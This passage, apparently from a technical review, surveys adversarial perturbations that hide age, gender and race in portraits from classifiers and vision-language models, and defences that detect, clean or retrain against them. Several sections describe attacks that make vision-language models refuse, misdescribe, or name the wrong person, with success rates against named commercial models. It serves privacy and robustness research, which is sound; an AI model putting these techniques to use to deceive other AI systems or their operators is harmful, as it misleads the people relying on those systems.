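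The perturbation budget matters much more for descriptions than for refusals. The refusal rate on LLaVA reached 75% to 80% at 8/255 and did not improve with a larger budget, and accuracy on unrelated questions stayed close to normal. The early plateau makes sense if refusing depends mostly on the first word of the reply. Suppressing mentions throughout a long description is harder, and the success rate climbed steeply only from 16/255. Someone worried only about direct questions could therefore use a much weaker perturbation than the default. LLaVA refused less often after 500 optimisation steps than after 200, because its replies began to degenerate into nonsense.

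Before the 100 steps begin, a small generator supplies a starting pattern for each photograph. Xing and colleagues found that it had learned to produce almost the same pattern every time. The patterns for different photographs had an average cosine similarity of 0.952, and 93.6% of their energy lay along a single direction. Starting from this pattern instead of zero raised suppression and refusals by 4 to 8 points. They now recommend replacing the generator with one fixed pattern, but they did not report how well that pattern works by itself. If it worked well, an app could add it to any photograph instantly.

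### Refusing some questions and answering others

PrivMark never sees an ordinary question during optimisation, so nothing in its loss protects the answers to one. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Who Can See Through You?*, had already added such protection. Their loss is

−0.6 · log p(refusal | private question) + 0.4 · log p(refusal | ordinary question),

averaged over several questions of each kind. It falls when the model refuses private questions and rises when it refuses ordinary ones.

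For testing they built VPI-COCO, a benchmark of 522 everyday photographs with 2,709 private and 4,149 ordinary questions. With a budget of only 6/255, the share of questions that each model answered changed as follows:

| Model | Private questions answered | Ordinary questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 77.5% → 23.6% | 95.2% → 90.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 93.6% → 13.6% | 97.0% → 94.7% |
| Otter | 93.1% → 24.8% | 93.4% → 88.6% |

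Without the term for ordinary questions, BLIP-2 answered only 74.8% of them, so the term prevents most of the failures to answer. These rates count a model as useful even when it answers an ordinary question wrongly, so PrivMark's accuracy figures are a stricter test.

The benchmark's private questions cover age, sex, income, education, occupation, location, health and marital status. But Fan and colleagues asked about age and sex only for photographs with nobody in them, where the model has to guess the owner's age or sex from toys, flowers or furniture. The answer rate fell from 97.1% to 14.8% for age and from 76.6% to 10.6% for sex. These results don't show whether the method would stop a model from estimating the age of a visible face.

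The perturbations gave weaker protection against private questions that were not used in the optimisation. InstructBLIP answered 31.6% of these questions and Otter answered 36.0%. Fan and colleagues describe the perturbations as "largely non-transferable" between models, apart from a slight effect between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, which have similar designs.

Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Answer It or Not?*, pursue the same goal with a budget of 16/255. They train the perturbation so that the model answers "Unknown" to private questions and gives its original answer to ordinary ones. At intervals during training, they shift the numbers that represent a private question to make the model less likely to answer "Unknown", and the perturbation has to overcome this. A simple classifier rejects any shift that would turn the question into a harmless one.

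In tests on BLIP-2 with 200 photographs, the new method produced "Unknown" for 93.0% of private questions and left answers to 92.4% of ordinary questions nearly unchanged. Most of these questions were not used in the optimisation. An earlier method, trained only on the private questions, scored 91.3% on private questions and 55.3% on ordinary ones. Rotating the picture lowered the new method's success on private questions to 62.0%.

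The share of changed answers overstates how well the perturbations transfer to other models. On InstructBLIP, 53.8% of the answers to private questions changed, but only 9.6% became "Unknown". Bai and colleagues count any different reply as a change, so the rest could be refusals, errors or the same information in different words. On LLaVA-1.5, only 10.4% of answers changed. A different loss function raised the share of "Unknown" on InstructBLIP to 17.3%, but four standard techniques for improving transfer between classifiers had little effect or made transfer worse.

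Only a few of the roughly 240 private questions concern age, gender or skin colour. Most are about details such as credit cards, passports and addresses, and Bai and colleagues give no separate results for the demographic questions. A model that outputs "Unknown" when asked for a card number might still identify a person's gender.

### Making the model wrong

Instead of changing how a model responds, an attacker can change what its image encoder picks up from the photograph. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection*, do this with a system called CloakDiff. It has no fixed pixel budget. A diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise, redraws the photograph while the software steers it in three ways:

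- The output of a CLIP image encoder should move towards that of an unrelated target picture.
- The links between words and parts of the picture inside the diffusion model should change.
- The layout of the picture should stay as it was.

Lu and colleagues tested the edited photographs on nine vision-language models that had not been used in the editing. The captions changed on all nine, but the amount of change is weak evidence about any particular attribute. They also measured how often three of the models correctly inferred sex on a separate dataset. Accuracy fell from 42% to 28% on Qwen2.5, from 32% to 14% on LLaVA and from 28% to 14% on MiniGPT-4. They report no results for age or race.

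Those figures are hard to interpret, because guessing between two answers would be right about half the time. The models scored 28% to 42% on the original photographs, which suggests that they often gave no usable answer. Lu and colleagues don't separate refusals from errors, so LLaVA may have mostly declined to answer after CloakDiff's edit, or it may have answered every time and been wrong for 86% of people. In the second case, anyone who noticed could reverse its answers to get mostly correct ones.

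CloakDiff also hides the original photograph inside the altered one so that the owner can recover it later. The same neural network hides and recovers the photograph, and recovery requires only the altered picture. Since the method as described has no secret key, a data collector with a copy of the network could restore the photograph and query a model about it.

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) give much stronger evidence that current models can be made to misidentify what an image shows. They used ordinary projected gradient descent against several public CLIP encoders, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, to bring a photograph's encoding close to that of another picture. They then gave the altered photographs to commercial and open models released by early 2026, whose own encoders had not been used in the attack.

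In one experiment they took photographs of ten celebrities and perturbed each one towards each of the other nine. They then asked four models to name the person in the 90 resulting pictures:

| Model | Did not name the real person | Named the chosen person |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 87.8% | 48.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.6% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 22.2% |

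The main results have no comparison with random noise, so the left column may include failures that would have happened anyway. The right column is stronger evidence, because a model would hardly ever name one particular wrong celebrity by accident. Zhang and colleagues left out GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because both decline to identify people. Both models still misjudged genuine historical photographs that had been perturbed towards the phrase "fake news". GPT 5.4 called them fake in 67.5% of attempts, and Claude in 37.5%.

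The celebrity test measured which name the model gave, not its judgments of age or gender. The attack's success still varied considerably depending on whether the two people had the same gender and race, so the encoders evidently represent such attributes. The test also shows that training a model to refuse does not protect against this kind of attack, because the model responds as it would to a different face from the one in the photograph.

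### Do perturbations made for classifiers carry over?

Xing and colleagues give as a reason for building PrivMark that perturbations aimed at classifiers "do not transfer to open-ended generation". They cite PrivacyNet among the earlier methods because it targets fixed labels. But they did not test PrivacyNet, or any other perturbation computed against a demographic classifier, on a vision-language model, and there appears to be no published measurement of the claim. They compared PrivMark with blurring, pixelation, two methods that mask or alter the region around a person, ImageProtector, and direct changes to the model's hidden states.

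A perturbation computed against DeepFace alone probably has little effect on vision-language models. It exploits the quirks of one small network, and even perturbations computed against one vision-language model often fail on another. A perturbation made to fool a classifier also isn't designed to make a model refuse to answer or to stop it from writing "she".

The claim is probably too strong as a general rule, though. Zhang and colleagues made their perturbations with CLIP encoders, which can themselves serve as classifiers, and these perturbations changed the free-text answers of commercial models. They point to earlier work in which perturbations that cause misrecognition transferred more reliably than those that inject instructions or break a model's safety rules, and they attribute this to low-level visual features that many models share. Perturbing a gender classifier is a form of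 misrecognition, so it might cause wrong answers in a vision-language model even if it never stops the model from answering. A simple test would be to perturb a set of portraits against FairFace, add random noise of the same size to copies of the originals, and ask a current model about both.

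## How visible the changes are to people

An adversarial perturbation is any change designed to cause a mistake, whether or not people can see it, as Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. On portraits, though, visibility usually matters, because people who post a photograph want it to look like the original, and an operator who notices signs of tampering can reject the picture. A paper's claim that its changes are "imperceptible" may rest only on a number that software calculates from the original and altered images.

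### Four substitutes for a viewer

The budget ε limits how much any one pixel value can change, but not how many values can change. Mean squared error is the average of the squared changes across all pixel values, so if every value changes by 8 levels, the error is 64.

Neither measure takes account of what the picture shows. Structural similarity (SSIM) partly does. It compares the two images in small windows and averages the results:

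SSIM = [(2μμ′ + c₁)(2κ + c₂)] / [(μ² + μ′² + c₁)(v + v′ + c₂)].

Here μ and μ′ are the average brightness of the window in each image, v and v′ are the variances, and κ is the covariance between the two windows. The constants c₁ ≈ 6.5 and c₂ ≈ 58.5 prevent division by very small numbers. Identical windows score 1.

Take a patch of curly hair, where brightness varies with a standard deviation of 40 levels, and a patch of smooth cheek, where it varies by only 3. Add noise that moves each pixel up or down by exactly ε at random. The average brightness stays the same, so only the variances matter:

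| Patch | Budget | Mean squared error | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 8/255 | 64 | 0.98 |
| Cheek | 8/255 | 64 | 0.54 |
| Hair | 26/255 | 676 | 0.83 |
| Cheek | 26/255 | 676 | 0.10 |

*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) notes that perturbations are more noticeable on flat areas than on textured ones, and that the eye is more sensitive to shifts in red and green than in blue. Its method therefore scales each change by an estimate of the smallest difference a person could see at that pixel. Elsayed and colleagues observed informally that small changes can look larger in dark regions, so a perturbation of the same size may be more visible on dark skin than on light skin.

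A picture can have a high average SSIM and still contain visible noise. If four fifths of a portrait is as textured as the hair and the rest is as smooth as the cheek, its average SSIM is 0.89 at 8/255, even though the visible noise is concentrated where people tend to look. An even change in brightness also barely lowers SSIM. Darkening the whole cheek by 8 levels produces the same mean squared error as the noise, but an SSIM above 0.99.

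Learned perceptual distance (LPIPS) runs both images through a trained image network and compares the network's internal features for each, with weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. A score of zero means no difference. Adversarial perturbations are designed to disturb the features of such networks, so LPIPS may register a difference that people can't see.

*RAID* (2025), a set of perturbed images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, gives an idea of typical scores. Average SSIM was 0.85 at 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255, and average LPIPS at the same levels was 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40. The paper does not call any of these perturbations imperceptible, because a good score shows only that the measured distortion is low.

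### Budgets in the demographic studies

The studies described so far allow very different amounts of change. The last column gives the mean squared error if every value moves by the full budget:

| Work | Budget | Largest mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Lazzaro and colleagues, image search | 4/255 | 16 |
| Fan and colleagues, refusals | 6/255 | 36 |
| Yang and colleagues, Invisible-Face | 8/255 | 64 |
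| Ghosh and colleagues, image search | 10/255 | 100 |
| Wang, Dong and colleagues, fairness | 12.75/255 | 163 |
| Bai and colleagues, refusals | 16/255 | 256 |
| Mithila, race classifier | 25.5/255 | 650 |
| Xing and colleagues, PrivMark | 26/255 | 676 |

PrivMark's budget allows more than ten times as much mean squared error as Invisible-Face's. Invisible-Face also changes only part of the face, so its error over the whole picture is even smaller. Success rates from the top and bottom of this table are therefore comparable only if the pictures look equally good.

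Methods that redraw the picture have no budget limiting the change to each pixel, so their claims about appearance need other support. Lu and colleagues describe CloakDiff's pictures as imperceptibly altered but report no test with viewers. They rely on LPIPS and on FID, which compares the overall statistics of two collections of images and gives little information about any single picture. CloakDiff's LPIPS was 10.85, apparently on a scale multiplied by 100, compared with 13.5 to 30.2 for four other methods, so its pictures were the least distorted by this measure. If so, its unscaled score is about 0.11, slightly higher than the average in RAID at 8/255, though the two papers used different pictures.

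Mirjalili and colleagues listed similarity "from a human perspective" first among the goals of their 2017 semi-adversarial network. They published example pictures but no similarity score or test with viewers. The output is grey, so at least that change is easy to see. Compressing and rebuilding the picture tends to blur fine lines. The average face that the network blends in has no wrinkles, freckles or stray hairs, so the blending probably softens the skin and leaves a faint trace of someone else's brows and jaw.

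### Whether viewers notice

The four studies below tested whether viewers notice perturbations, but the perturbations were made for purposes other than fooling demographic classifiers. The closest is *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), whose perturbations stop image generators from learning a person's face. Twenty-six volunteers saw 30 pairs of celebrity portraits at each of three perturbation budgets, with the original and perturbed versions side by side. They could pick the first picture, the second, or "both images are the same". They identified the perturbed one 35% of the time at 4/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255.

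The paper treats the 35% score as chance, since there were three options, and concludes that nobody could see the changes at 4/255. But every pair contained a perturbed picture, so "the same" was always wrong, and a volunteer who honestly reported seeing no difference would have scored 0%, not 33%. *IAP* (2025), which hides a perturbation in a small patch of the image, also let people answer that both pictures looked clean. Its 28 participants, all with a background in machine learning, found only 4.2% of its patches, far fewer than they would have found by guessing, and 94.5% of those made by a standard method. Some of the volunteers in the portrait study may therefore have seen the changes even at 4/255.

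The largest of the four studies, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), used photographs of birds. 330 people recruited online each judged 50 pictures, one at a time. They did poorly at 1/255 and 2/255, but recognised perturbed pictures more than half the time at 4/255 and over 80% of the time at 8/255. Detection was easier than it would be on a social network, because the survey began with examples of what to look for and each bird appeared in five versions, four of them perturbed. The rates also overstate how well people could tell perturbed pictures from unperturbed ones, since someone who answered "perturbed" every time would have found every perturbation.

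Perturbations of size 8/255 are not reliably invisible, since people in these studies who were looking for them often found them. Someone scrolling past a portrait, with no original to compare it with, would presumably notice less, but none of these studies measured that.

How visible a perturbation is depends on the method as well as the budget. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested attacks that make a vision-language model describe a different picture from the one it receives. At 16/255, ten viewers flagged 84% of one method's images but only about 30% of another's. Attackers may not want to use a smaller budget, because it makes the attacks less successful. On three GPT-6 models, which the attackers had no access to, no method succeeded more than 20% of the time at 4/255. The best method reached 44% to 51% at 8/255 and about 70%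 at 16/255. Grok 4.7 was much easier to fool, with 98% success at 8/255. A perturbation meant to change what GPT-6 reports about a portrait may therefore need a budget at which many viewers would notice it. Age and gender could be easier to change than the whole description, but the paper did not test them separately.

### Whether the changes shift people's judgement

A viewer can notice a perturbation and still see the same person. A change that looks like harmless noise may also alter how viewers perceive the person, which is more troubling for these experiments.

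Elsayed and colleagues tested this with pictures of animals and vegetables. They altered each picture to fool ten networks at once, with the networks' input blurred roughly as the human eye would blur it. Each pixel could change by up to 32/255 of its range, which is enough to notice but too little to change what an unhurried viewer would call the object. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a flickering pattern, and then chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog".

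People made more mistakes on the perturbed pictures than on the originals. To check that lower picture quality alone wasn't the cause, Elsayed and colleagues added the same perturbations upside down to other copies. The flipped perturbations had the same amount of noise but fooled two unseen networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. In the cat and dog task, 22 of 35 people did worse with the perturbation the right way up. In another test, neither label was correct, so people had to call an aeroplane a cat or a dog, for example. With a perturbation budget of 40/255, they chose the perturbation's target label more often than chance.

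Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. Participants saw two versions of one picture, perturbed in different ways, and chose which looked more like, for instance, a cat. The picture could show something else, such as an omelette. In three experiments with 389, 396 and 389 people, the choices agreed with the perturbation more often than the 50% expected by chance, by an average of 3 to 5 percentage points in the first experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two. The effect grew with the budget.

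These effects are real but very small. In the third of these experiments, people followed the perturbation on 52% of trials at 2/255, as would happen if it determined 4% of their choices and the rest were coin flips. An unseen network followed it on 85.3% of trials, which corresponds to about 71% of choices by the same calculation. Even at 16/255, people made few mistakes when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them what a perturbed picture showed.

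Earlier evidence that people and networks agree about adversarial images is more disputed. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), people tried to guess which label a network had given to a picture with a small visible patch near its border, and 87% of them did better than chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes most of this kind of agreement to educated guesses based on colour and other superficial features, helped by a short list of possible answers. When its experiments controlled for these factors, agreement fell nearly to chance. This criticism applies less to the work by Veerabadran and colleagues, whose participants gave different answers about the same pair of pictures depending on which object the question named.

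### What a shift would mean for gender and age

Elsayed and colleagues count a network as fooled if its answer differs from the label people gave the clean picture. This assumes that the perturbation hasn't changed the right answer, which is reasonable for a picture of a cat but less so for a face. Some labels, such as gender, record people's impression of a face, so if the perturbation changes that impression, the label should change too.

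Three crowd workers label each face for FairFace, and the answer given by at least two of them becomes the label. If a perturbation raises each worker's chance of calling a face male from 30% to 55%, the chance that the label is "male" rises from 22% to 57%. A classifier that switches from "female" to "male" on this picture would then give the answer that new workers would probably give.

Age is continuous, so even a small change in how old someone looks matters. If a perturbation raises a model's estimate from 17 to 22, and the average guess of human viewers from 17 to 20, then only two of the five years are an error that people don't share. An automated age check would still overestimate the person's age, but a shop assistant looking at the same picture might too. For someone protecting their privacy, the three-year shift would hide their age from people as well as software, but the portrait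 would no longer look quite like them.

Neither Elsayed and colleagues nor Veerabadran and colleagues tested gender or age. Their results suggest that most faces would keep their apparent gender at 8/255 or 10/255, since people still named perturbed objects correctly at larger budgets. Faces that already look ambiguous are the most likely exceptions. Elsayed and colleagues show one cat, chosen because it already looked rather like a dog, that seemed more dog-like to them at only 8/255, even when they looked at it for a long time. At larger budgets, faces in *Simultaneous Adversarial Training* did look visibly older or younger. A study could separate changes in a face's appearance from the fooling of the model by showing the original photographs to one group of viewers and the perturbed versions to another, then subtracting the difference between the groups' answers from the change in the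 model's.

### Visible edits that look natural

In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019) aimed for visible changes that people would accept as natural, such as a pair of glasses. They edited faces with Fader Networks, generators with an adjustable control for each attribute. To fool a gender classifier, the software follows the gradient back through the classifier and the generator, then adjusts only the attribute controls, not individual pixels. This requires full access to the classifier.

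The classifier was 99.7% accurate on unedited CelebA photographs. Joshi and colleagues edited 500 of them and compared their method with trying ten random settings of the controls and keeping the most damaging one. The last two rows use AttGAN, a different generator:

| Attributes edited | Accuracy, optimised edit | Accuracy, worst of ten random edits |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 52% | 89% |
| Age | 35% | 96% |
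| Nose shape | 14% | 90% |
| Age, chubbiness and pale skin | 1% | 81% |
| Five attributes, AttGAN | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| Six attributes, AttGAN | 39.4% | 40.4% |

With Fader Networks, a few controls were enough to defeat the classifier almost completely. With AttGAN, the optimisation did no better than random trials, and with five attributes it did much worse.

The edits also show that a pixel budget is a poor guide to whether a picture looks natural. The largest change to a single value was 1.74. If values run from −1 to 1, as that figure implies, this is about 222 levels out of 255, more than eight times PrivMark's budget. Dark frames on pale skin can easily cause a change that large without looking like tampering.

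Joshi and colleagues claim that the edited faces look natural, but they did not have viewers rate the faces in their main experiments. They also show some edited faces that are severely distorted but that the classifier still labelled correctly.

It is also unclear how many of the new labels are mistakes. Glasses don't change a person's gender, so a classifier that changes its answer because of them is wrong. But Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that generators have trouble separating attributes. If more men than women wear glasses in the training photographs, the control for glasses may also make the face a little more masculine. People use noses, eyebrows and moustaches to judge gender, so they might have changed their answers on some of these faces too. An edit that makes someone look older can fool a gender classifier, but a model of apparent age would be right to raise its estimate.

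## Detecting perturbed images and recovering the true attribute

Most of the success rates so far come from classifiers that process a perturbed photograph like any other. Someone who suspects a perturbation can reverse the classifier's answer, clean the picture, or train a new classifier. How well a perturbation works therefore depends on who acts last. A person who posts a protected portrait can't alter the copies that others have saved, so a data collector can return to them years later with better tools. At an age check, by contrast, the operator has to choose a defence first, and a teenager can keep changing the photograph until a version gets through.

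### Reversing the answer

If a perturbation makes a gender classifier wrong on 95% of portraits, a collector can reverse its answers, as with the semi-adversarial networks. If men and women are equally common and the classifier errs equally often on both, its answer carries

1 + e · log₂ e + (1 − e) · log₂(1 − e)

bits of information about gender, where e is the error rate. At e = 0.95 that is 0.71 bits out of a possible 1, the same as for a classifier that is right 95% of the time. It falls to 0.03 bits at an error rate of 60% and to zero at 50%.

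Even a 50% error rate does not always prevent a collector from recovering the true attribute. A classifier that is wrong about everyone under 40 and right about everyone over 40 could have an average error rate of 50%, but a collector who can see roughly how old people are would know when to reverse its output.

Reversing the classifier's answers works only if the collector knows which pictures were altered. Suppose an app has altered 1,000 of 10,000 portraits, and a classifier is wrong on 95% of the altered ones and 3% of the rest, which makes it 87.8% accurate overall. If a detector flags 96% of the altered portraits and 1% of the others, and the collector reverses every flagged answer, overall accuracy rises to 95.6%, and accuracy on the altered portraits rises from 5% to 91%.

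Yang and colleagues acknowledge this problem for attributes with two labels, but argue that it matters less for Invisible-Face because age and race have more. With five equally common race labels and errors spread evenly, a collector who rules out the classifier's answer and guesses among the other four is right only 24% of the time. But if the perturbation usually turns a given label into the same wrong one, the collector can perturb some photographs of people whose race is known, record how the labels change, and use that record to infer the true labels of other photographs. In the setting that Yang and colleagues describe, the collector doesn't need a detector, because the platform alters the photographs before publishing them.

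### Detecting a perturbation

*From Pixels to Trajectory* describes a detector called TRAIT, which uses copies of a model that developers normally throw away. It works in four steps:

1. The developer saves a copy of the model after every pass through the training data.
2. For each new photograph, the software measures how far each copy's answer is from the final model's. The result is a series of numbers that shows how the answer settled during training.
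3. A small network removes noise from the series, and a Fourier transform converts it into frequencies.
4. A detector trained only on unperturbed photographs flags any series that looks unusual.

This can work because the attacker tunes the perturbation to the final model, and the earlier copies of it respond to the pixels somewhat differently. The Fourier transform was essential. On CIFAR-10, a set of small object pictures, TRAIT caught 97.9% of one attack's images with the transform and 43.2% without it.

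TRAIT's test on an age estimator is one of the few recent tests of any defence for a demographic model. The estimator had trained for 60 passes on APPA-REAL, a set of 7,591 faces with known ages. Against four gradient-based attacks, including the gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, TRAIT caught at least 96% of the perturbed photographs while rejecting 1% of the normal ones. The attacks had full access to the estimator but not to its earlier copies. The test did not include perturbations made on another model or generators that redraw the face.

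Even at a false alarm rate of 1%, false alarms can outnumber correct ones. If 100 of 100,000 uploads are perturbed, TRAIT would catch about 96 of them but also flag 999 unperturbed images, so only about one alarm in eleven would be correct. That is tolerable if a flagged user only has to show an identity document, but much less so if the service closes the account.

The detector also needs a lot of computation. The paper reports 28.5% extra waiting time, but this assumes that all the copies run at once, and the detector still has to run 60 networks instead of one. Ten copies may be enough, since using only the first ten kept detection above 95% on CIFAR-10. An operator who downloads a finished model, such as FairFace, would normally have none of the earlier copies.

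An attacker who knows about TRAIT can try to imitate a normal series. The paper tested this on CIFAR-10 by giving the attacker every saved copy and minimising

(loss that misleads the final model) + λ · (distance between the two series),

where the two series belong to the perturbed and the original picture. When the attacker had to keep the series very close together, the share of pictures that fooled the model fell to 3.3%, from 76% with a looser limit. TRAIT still caught 95.2% of the successful ones, with a false alarm rate of 2.4%.

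This is encouraging, but the attack could have been stronger. It was based on the gradient sign method, which is weaker than attacks that take many steps. It also matched the raw series, whereas a more direct attack would lower the detector's final score. Nobody appears to have tried either improvement against the age estimator.

Older detectors for perturbed faces had a different weakness. They learned to recognise one attack but missed others. In *FaceGuard*, Deb, Liu and Jain (2020) showed that a network trained to detect gradient sign perturbations failed on those made by projected gradient descent. They trained their own detector against a generator that kept producing new perturbations and had a term in its loss that rewarded variety. The detector then identified six kinds of attack that were not in its training data with 98.7% to 99.8% accuracy, depending on the dataset.

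FaceGuard protected face matchers, and no one seems to have published a test of it on age, gender or skin tone classifiers. Its results show that detecting a perturbation is easier than undoing one. On unaltered faces, the matcher ArcFace found 99.8% of true matches. The attacks reduced this to an average of 34.3%, and FaceGuard's purifier raised it only to 77.5%.

### Cleaning the picture

Shrinking the picture is the form of purification that takes the least compute. Reducing a crop from 224 to 64 pixels on each side merges about 12 pixels into one. If the perturbation randomly raises or lowers each original pixel by 8 levels, averaging leaves a typical change of 8/√12, or about 2.3 levels. But a perturbation that shifts whole patches of neighbouring pixels in the same direction is barely reduced.

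JPEG compression divides the picture into small blocks, describes each as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of every pattern to a multiple of some step. If the step is 40, a perturbation that raises a pattern's strength from 3 to 15 is erased, because both values round to zero. Raising the strength from 15 to 27 changes the rounded value from zero to 40, so compression can also enlarge parts of a perturbation. Compression usually hurts the attacker more than it helps, and strong compression halved PrivMark's effect on descriptions.

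Generative restoration goes further by having a network replace the fine detail. In *PrivacyProber*, Rot and colleagues tried to recover hidden attributes from LFW, MUCT and Adience portraits that several privacy methods had altered. Their recovery methods include inpainting, in which a network fills in missing parts of an image, and reconstruction, which rebuilds the image from its basic structure. They recovered considerable information whichever privacy method had been used, though some methods resisted recovery much better than others.

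Recovery can also serve as a detector. If cleaning a photograph changes the classifier's answer a great deal, someone has probably tampered with it. An early version shrank each portrait to 64 pixels, enlarged it again with a network that adds plausible facial detail, and compared the gender classifier's probabilities p before and q after with the score

D = Σ (p − q) · ln(p / q),

summed over the two labels. If the probability of "male" goes from 0.1 to 0.8, the score is 2.5. If it goes from 0.90 to 0.88, the score is 0.004. The method needs no examples of altered pictures.

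Two of the privacy methods in the test appeared earlier: the optimised perturbations of Chhabra and colleagues, and FlowSAN, the chain of semi-adversarial networks. For each method and dataset, the detector had to separate 698 altered portraits from 698 originals. The numbers below give the chance that it scored a random altered portrait higher than a random original, so 0.5 is guessing:

| Method that altered the portraits | LFW | MUCT | Adience |
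|---|---|---|---|
| Chhabra and colleagues | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Gradient sign | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| FlowSAN, three networks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| FlowSAN, five networks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

Detection was nearly perfect on two datasets and much worse on Adience, which has more photographs taken in difficult conditions. Most false alarms were blurred or noisy unperturbed photographs that the cleaning step improved enough to change the classifier's prediction. Portraits from social media are often blurred or noisy too, so the Adience results may better indicate how well detection would work on them.

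A second detector, trained on examples, had the opposite strengths. When trained on FlowSAN portraits, it recognised FlowSAN perfectly on all three datasets but scored only 0.60 to 0.89 on the other two methods. When trained on the perturbations of Chhabra and colleagues on LFW, it scored 0.53 to 0.54 on the same perturbations in the other datasets. Combining the first detector with the FlowSAN-trained one raised the score for FlowSAN on Adience to about 0.99, but the perturbations of Chhabra and colleagues remained hard to detect there, at 0.64.

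These scores may overstate how well the cleaning detector works, because it appears to have used the same gender classifiers that the perturbations were made to fool. If the perturbation doesn't fool the classifier, cleaning would hardly change the prediction and the detector would mistake the portrait for an original, though the collector would already have the correct gender.

### Perturbations built to survive

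The maker of a perturbation can include the cleaning in the optimisation. Instead of minimising the loss J on the perturbed picture alone, the software minimises its average over many processed versions,

average over t of J(t(x + δ), target),

where each t is a random amount of shrinking, compression or blurring. The result changes larger patches and coarser patterns, which purification can't remove without also damaging the face. One obstacle is that rounding, as in JPEG, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the software needs a smooth substitute for that step.

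Invisible-Face trains its generator against a substitute network that tries to remove the perturbations. Yang and colleagues vary this network's strength at random so that the generator doesn't learn to withstand only one kind of cleaning. They count the classifiers' answers on the cleaned pictures half as much as those on the uncleaned ones.

Denoisers had little effect on the resulting perturbations. The perturbations' success rate was 69.7% after inpainting and 83.9% after reconstruction, both recovery methods from *PrivacyProber*. This seems to be the only test of those methods on a privacy tool from 2025 or 2026.

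The remaining success rates are hard to interpret. A success means the classifier gets gender, age and race all wrong, so after inpainting it got at least one of them right on 30.3% of photographs. A collector who wants only gender might do better or worse. Some of the remaining errors may also come from the cleaning. Yang and colleagues say that the reconstructed pictures lack the cues needed to recognise attributes. If so, the classifier might fail on reconstructed originals too. Applying the same cleaning to unprotected photographs for comparison would make the results clearer.

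Privacy tools can also aim to make their edits less noticeable. Rot, Križaj and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Gender Privacy with Photo-Realistic Fusion of Disentangled Spatial Segments*, generate realistic portraits with obscured gender, partly because earlier methods degraded images too much for uses in which people inspect them. This should make tampering harder to spot by eye, but it doesn't necessarily help against a detector that relies on changes in the classifier's output.

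### Training on perturbed photographs

A collector with pairs of protected and original photographs can run an ordinary classifier on the originals, label the protected versions with its predictions, and train a new classifier on those, which is simpler than training a denoiser. This generalises the reversal argument to any number of labels, since the new classifier can learn any consistent pattern in the errors without restoring the picture.

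Terhörst, Huber and colleagues proposed in 2020 testing privacy methods against this kind of opponent, who knows the method and adapts to it. They based their protocols on Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Few of the methods in this literature have a key. The published error rates for semi-adversarial networks come from classifiers trained on ordinary photographs. Yang and colleagues assume that collectors can train their own models, but report no test with a classifier retrained on Invisible-Face pictures.

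Small perturbations probably can't withstand retraining. Yang and colleagues accept that people can often still see gender in the protected portraits, so a classifier can still learn it from the picture. The collector does have to notice that retraining is necessary, and then obtain or make many protected examples. A perturbation can therefore make mass collection harder for a while, which may be useful, but it can't permanently hide an attribute that anyone can see.

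The operator of an age check or a search engine can use the same idea in advance. Adversarial training looks for network weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ of J(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

which means that the network trains on the most damaging perturbation found for each picture, with the correct label. If each search takes ten gradient steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation.

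*Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) tested adversarial training on CelebA attributes. Ordinary networks classified about 89% of clean photographs correctly, but their accuracy collapsed under three gradient attacks. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to between 72% and 76%, which still leaves about one perturbed photograph in four with the wrong label. The three attacks are similar, and one of them supplied the training examples, so the network might do worse against a generator or an attack with a larger budget.

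Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed photographs. *VanillaBench* (2026) measured this loss for general image classifiers. On ImageNet, adversarially trained models classified 50% to 84% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 93.6% for the reference model without such training. Differences in architecture explain part of that gap, but accuracy was still substantially lower when the benchmark compared models of the same design.

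Gender has two labels instead of ImageNet's thousand, so the loss of accuracy may well be smaller. The closest evidence from faces is old and concerns face matching. When Deb and colleagues trained a face matcher on gradient sign perturbations, its accuracy on clean faces fell from 99.13% to 98.27%, which roughly doubled the number of errors. In an age check, lower accuracy would mean more honest adults turned away, more children let through, or both.

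Training one model to resist adversarial noise doesn't protect other models. Shukla trained a smile detector to ignore such noise, but the same noise still fooled the gender classifier. There appears to be no published test of adversarial training on FairFace, DeepFace or MiVOLO, so its downsides for the demographic classifiers in common use are unknown.

### Recovering gender from stored features

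The most successful recovery attack in this area, presented in *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement*, infers gender from the protected templates that a face matcher stores rather than from images. Its results are not direct evidence about perturbed pixels, but they show how a privacy method can pass the usual tests and still fail.

After intercepting one template, the attacker takes three steps:

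1. Protect a set of faces whose gender is known, with equal numbers of men and women.
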